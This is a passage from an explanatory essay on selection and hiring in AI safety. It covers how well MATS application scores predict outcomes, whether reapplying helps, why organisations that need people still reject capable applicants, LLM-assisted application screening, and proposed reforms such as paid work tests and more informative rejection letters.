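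Selecting on several qualities at once can further hide how much each one matters. Someone who gets into MATS with a poor coding score probably has another strength, such as an impressive research record. Among fellows, the correlation between coding scores and performance can therefore vanish or turn negative, even if coding ability helps everyone.

It's hard to say how much of the MATS result this explains. Successful and unsuccessful applicants' coding scores overlapped a good deal, so range restriction alone probably doesn't explain the result, but the trade-off with other strengths could. At Yale, organisers admitted most of the people they interviewed in the two spring cohorts, where range restriction should be weaker, and still found correlations of −0.23 and 0.01, though the samples were tiny. Correcting for range restriction is also hard. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in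 *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, describe flaws in how earlier meta-analyses corrected for it, and other psychologists dispute their remedy.

There is better evidence that MATS can identify weak applications. In 2026 it combined applicants' research, technical and soft skills into one score. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* covers 1,683 applicants who chose the empirical track. Mentors put 0.9% of the lowest-scoring fifth on their lists, compared with 28.7% of the highest-scoring fifth. Part of that gap arises because the score helped decide which applications mentors saw. But among the applicants who reached mentors, the shares still work out to about 5% and 29%.

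This doesn't justify an exact cutoff. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* proposes one at around the 30th to 40th percentile of applicants who reached the mentors. But in its table, mentors listed 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth and only 2% of the fourth-lowest tenth.

Mentors' choices are also selection decisions, so they may miss the same qualities the score misses. Later publications are a more independent measure, and applications did predict them to some extent. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a model based on application data scored a fellow who later published above one who didn't 72–78% of the time. Those figures are probably too high, because the samples had only 21 to 87 fellows and the analysis tested the model on the same people it was fitted to.

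Selectors probably can pick out many clearly unsuitable applicants but struggle to rank the good ones. MATS describes fine distinctions within the top fifth as "largely guesswork". A narrow miss is therefore much weaker evidence of poor fit than a very low score, but applicants rarely learn which they had.

### Applying again

People who had applied to MATS before did much better in 2026 than first-time applicants. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors listed 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants and 6.2% of the 1,633 newcomers. Among those who reached the mentors on the empirical track, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. Returning applicants made up 86 of the 188 people listed, so an earlier rejection doesn't rule anyone out.

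This doesn't prove that persistence works. People who came close the first time are more likely to try again, so returning applicants may have been stronger all along. Others may have gained skills in the meantime, or learned how to fill in the form. The data don't record when people had applied before or how far they got, so MATS can't separate these explanations. A fairer test would be to encourage a random half of the people who narrowly missed out to reapply, then compare how many in each half eventually got in.

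Until someone runs such a test, the case for reapplying is strongest for people who got far last time or have improved since. A new paper or finished project gives selectors more evidence to judge, whereas resubmitting the same application mostly repeats the earlier assessment.

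## Why organisations that need people reject capable applicants

AI safety will need more people "across the board", according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Yet many vacancies draw hundreds of applications, and most fellowships reject more than 90% of applicants. Applicants who have read that the field is talent-constrained, meaning it lacks suitable people more than it lacks money, may wonder why nobody wants to hire them.

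People in the field have offered several explanations. More than one can be true, but they differ on whether the rejected applicants could have done the work.

### A shortage of specific skills

80,000 Hours began promoting the idea of "talent gaps" in 2015 and tried to clear up the resulting confusion in 2018 with *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*. The article argued that fields usually lack people with particular skills rather than talented people in general. AI safety, for example, needed researchers who could do field-defining work in machine learning, and people who could run a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff. The narrower the profile, the harder the job is to fill, so a talent gap may be a sign that most people can't easily help. Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours repeated the point in the discussion under *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a medical graduate's account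 of 20 failed applications.

80,000 Hours also gave a stricter definition, under which an organisation is talent-constrained if someone who could get a reasonably important job there would typically help it more by taking the job than by earning money elsewhere and donating. Such an organisation can still reject 99% of applicants, because the definition only concerns people good enough to be hired.

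If specific skills are the problem, jobs that require them should stay open while other jobs fill easily. The comments on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* offer some evidence of this. Someone who works on an animal advocacy job board reported that employers had readvertised 18% of about 380 high-impact jobs, compared with 2.5% of the others. But the board's definition of "high-impact" took skill shortages into account, so the comparison is partly circular. Another commenter knew of dozens or even hundreds of people they would be keen to hire as researchers, but struggled to find anyone who could develop and carry out a research strategy independently.

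Similarly, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes generalist openings that attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Senior operations jobs are especially hard to fill, because most candidates have either experience or commitment to the mission, but not both. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) names research managers and executives as scarce. Experienced project managers and executive coaches can make excellent research managers without being great researchers, but most people drawn to the field want to do research themselves.

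Many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for. This could be because too few applicants are suitable or because the bar is set too high.

The skills explanation doesn't cover every job. Even in 2018, 80,000 Hours had seen some positions that were once hard to fill attract so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell which were best. Where the skills explanation does apply, the rejected person probably couldn't have done that job, at least not yet, though they may be very good at something else.

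### Too few people to manage and train

Open Philanthropy's 2018 search for research analysts is the clearest case of an employer blaming its own limits for rejecting capable applicants. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed committed to the mission. The process had a CV screen, three remote work tests, an interview and a three-month in-person trial. Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to the trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of those 12, plus one person who had done so well on the tests that no trial was needed.

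In most cases the hiring team couldn't tell who suited the job until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was new to Open Philanthropy, so staff had no finished examples to show people and couldn't explain clearly how they would judge the results. Muehlhauser thought writing the missing training materials could take years. He concluded that the pool of talent was strong but Open Philanthropy's ability to "assess and deploy" it was weak. In the 2019 discussion he called the organisation perhaps the extreme opposite of Teach for America, which places large numbers of graduates in schools.

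Muehlhauser suspected that several of the people turned away could excel at Open Philanthropy in the future, though that doesn't mean they could have started straight away. Eight of the 12 people on the trial didn't get jobs, and his account doesn't show how many were a poor fit and how many needed more training than anyone could give.

The same problem came up when MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations look for people who need almost no supervision. AI may be making this worse. Interviewees found that experienced engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted bad code without noticing. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. These are impressions from interviews, and a few larger organisations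 didn't fit the pattern because they had enough capacity to grow but couldn't get approval for more positions.

A shortage of managers is a shortage of a specific skill, but a junior applicant rejected because of it may be perfectly able to do the work with a supervisor. One way to test this explanation would be to see whether organisations that gain managers then hire more of the kind of people they used to reject.

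### Too few people to judge new projects

A field may also have money and able people but too few trusted evaluators to decide whom to back. This is called a vetting constraint. *EA is vetting-constrained*, a March 2019 post on the EA Forum, was partly a response to the medical graduate's account, but it is about funding new organisations more than screening job applicants. Its author, who was anonymous at the time, argued that:

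- EA has billions of dollars available in total.
- Many talented people want EA jobs and can't get them at the established organisations.
- At least 10 to 20 young organisations would use the money to employ such people. The author knew at least five of the founders.
- Funders don't have enough staff to assess these organisations, so they hold off or fund established ones instead.

If all this is true, hiring more grantmakers would lead to more organisations and eventually more jobs.

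The last premise is the most disputed. The author's evidence for it was mostly anecdotal. One funder told a start-up that it lacked the expertise to evaluate the project and relied more on references. Another start-up approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision and admitted that it couldn't review the application properly. The author accepted that high standards probably explained some rejections too. The two causes are hard to separate because a funder only needs to vet applicants if it has standards.

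Denise Melchin, who managed a fund for projects that build the EA movement, replied that her fund had time to spare. It had received fewer applications than expected and funded about a quarter of them. She was fairly confident that half weren't good enough, and a closer look at the borderline ones usually confirmed her first impression. In her area, mentoring and active outreach were scarcer than vetting. A year later she was still getting only about 12 applications per round.

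Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought the idea of a vetting bottleneck was roughly right, but that the bottleneck "isn't in vetting precisely". Funders had already picked some of the easiest projects. Many of the rest had a vague idea or an inexperienced team, and needed advice as well as assessment. She wanted more experienced grantmakers and mentors but suspected that lowering standards would do harm. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, thought extra grantmakers would help less than people expected, because they would still have to consult the same few busy experts.

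Melchin's reply is good evidence against a vetting constraint at her own fund, but it can't show whether AI safety has one. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that the field has only a few dozen grantmakers worldwide, too few for its needs, and that many of them have little professional experience.

If the vetting explanation is right, some rejected applicants could have done good work at organisations that never got funded, though this doesn't mean existing employers misjudged them. Employers face a similar vetting problem when they hire. *Your goal isn't really to get a job*, another EA Forum thread, includes the point that an employer may do better with one candidate known to be good than with several who are probably better but whose skills are very hard to verify.

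### Who knows whom

Raemon, who works on the discussion site LessWrong, attributed most of these shortages to what he called a network constraint. According to his 2019 post *Dealing with Network Constraints (My Model of EA Careers)*, new projects have neither the money nor the time for a long search, so founders work with people they already know. The work often doesn't require exceptional ability. Raemon guessed that LessWrong's team was between the 60th and 90th percentile for overall competence. When he joined, the team was two people who already knew him well.

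This explanation implies more strongly than the others that rejected applicants could have done the work. But meeting more people doesn't create many jobs. LessWrong was hiring about one person a year, and Raemon accepted that organisations and new projects couldn't absorb thousands of newcomers.

Networks can matter a lot even in an open hiring round. At Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found that 90% of the 58 people who did best on the work tests had heard about the job through several sources in the organisation's existing networks, and none had come through cold outreach. The graders didn't know whose tests they were marking, so favouritism alone doesn't explain this. People in the network may have been better prepared, but Muehlhauser also worried that one test rewarded familiarity with particular ideas.

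The people MATS interviewed in 2025 gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a trusted colleague's endorsement, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. They had little time to supervise anyone, so a bad hire was a serious problem. Their reliance on personal knowledge and endorsements makes it harder for experienced people from other fields to get hired. In interviews published in 2026, three organisations said they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field, and some screening questions about values relied on applicants knowing the community's vocabulary or having attended its events. Some of the doubts about outsiders had a basis, though. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

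### Good enough or the best

In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Siobhan Ball argued that most applicants could do ordinary communications or fundraising jobs well enough, so spending months searching for the best one wasn't worthwhile. A commenter replied by citing a survey from the previous year, in which EA leaders estimated how much more their first-choice candidate was worth than their second. The median estimate was $50,000 for junior hires and $225,000 for senior ones.

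Ball didn't trust the survey, which she said had only seven respondents. Another commenter doubted that employers could reliably identify the best candidate, and suggested they might pick someone else if they reran the round with different questions. Respondents had also seen their first choice at work but could only imagine how the other candidate would have done.

The same commenter estimated from the survey that the second choice would still have provided about two-thirds of the job's total value. Employers who see a gap this large between their first and second choices will reject people they believe could do the job, even when they have plenty of managers and their tests work well.

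### When everyone applies more

If the number of jobs is fixed, each extra application helps the sender at other applicants' expense. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs:

| Applications per person | Applications per job | Average chance per application | Expected offers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 2% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.5% | 0.1 |

One person who sends 20 applications while everyone else sends five can expect nearly 0.4 offers. If everyone sends 20, the average applicant does four times the work and can expect no more offers than when everyone sent five. Advice to apply widely can therefore be good for each person who follows it without helping applicants as a group.

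Applying isn't entirely zero-sum, because an applicant can fill a place that would otherwise stay empty or be better than the person who would otherwise have been hired. Muehlhauser thought three of the five people Open Philanthropy hired each had at least a 25% chance of not applying if they hadn't been encouraged to.

Aird also told applicants not to worry about wasting employers' time, because a busy employer can reject a larger share of applicants at each stage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, agreed. A critic of his advice pointed out that applying widely leaves less time for each application. One person interviewed in 2026 reported that recruiters spent about 30 seconds on each CV.

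Language models can take over much of this work, as they did at MATS in summer 2026. The first screen removed 212 applications, about a tenth of the total. Scores based on model-graded rubrics then helped cut another 1,187 before any mentor saw them. Mentors ranked about 65% of the remaining applicants or invited them to a work test or interview.

On the empirical research track, research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.85 for applicants whose experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 for those whose experience was in a distant one. Someone from a distant field who did equally well on all three parts would lose a fifth of their total score. This may be reasonable if relevant experience predicts good work, but it puts newcomers from other professions at a disadvantage before any mentor has seen their application.

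The models also recommended whether each applicant should advance with each mentor. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* explains that mentors saw these recommendations but made their own rankings. Applicants, however, may not use language models to write any part of the application unless a test or form specifically allows it, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

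### What employers could change

Several proposed reforms would reduce what applicants lose when an application fails. Open Philanthropy paid people for its remote tests so that those without savings could finish them. Some commenters in 2019 wanted every employer to do this, while others pointed out that small organisations might not be able to afford it.

Employers disagree about how long to test people. Some of those MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates. Others thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether someone could work independently. Muehlhauser doubted that Open Philanthropy could judge people in much less than four to six weeks, so four weeks may be about the shortest useful trial for similar work.

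It would be easier for employers to publish the number of applicants, as 80,000 Hours suggested in 2018. The medical graduate also wanted them to state how long the process would take and how many people had received a "personalised" invitation. Ball often got no reply when she asked employers for their numbers.

Employers could also share assessments. In 2018, Open Philanthropy reused the tests one applicant had taken for GiveWell and, with permission, referred the applicant to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hired them. A commenter on *Every forum post on EA career choice and job search* suggested making this more common, and wondered whether strong candidates were burning out because they reached the test stage so often. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* proposes letting people who narrowly miss out on one fellowship go straight to an interview at another. MATS already lets people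 reach many mentors through one general application. But if employers share results, one bad result could rule someone out of several jobs, as with the pymetrics games.

Better rejection letters would help too. *EA is vetting-constrained* describes its author's grant application, which seemed to have a 20% chance of success. The one-word answer, "No", gave no hint of what to change. The author calculated that it contained about 0.3 bits of information, compared with one bit for the result of a coin toss.

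In 2026, an applicant compared rejection letters from 26 AI safety organisations. Almost all encouraged people to apply again, which is poor advice for someone who is applying for work that doesn't suit them. Nearly half recommended BlueDot, which runs introductory courses that many applicants would already have taken. ML4Good, a training programme, had seven versions of its letter, including ones for people who were overqualified or better suited to another track. The applicant recommended that organisations write at least two versions, one for people who just missed out and one for those who need much more preparation.

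The comparison didn't measure whether better letters keep anyone in the field. Personal feedback takes time, and in some countries it can expose employers to legal claims. But a programme that has ranked its applicants already knows roughly who came close, and could tell those people so in a sentence.
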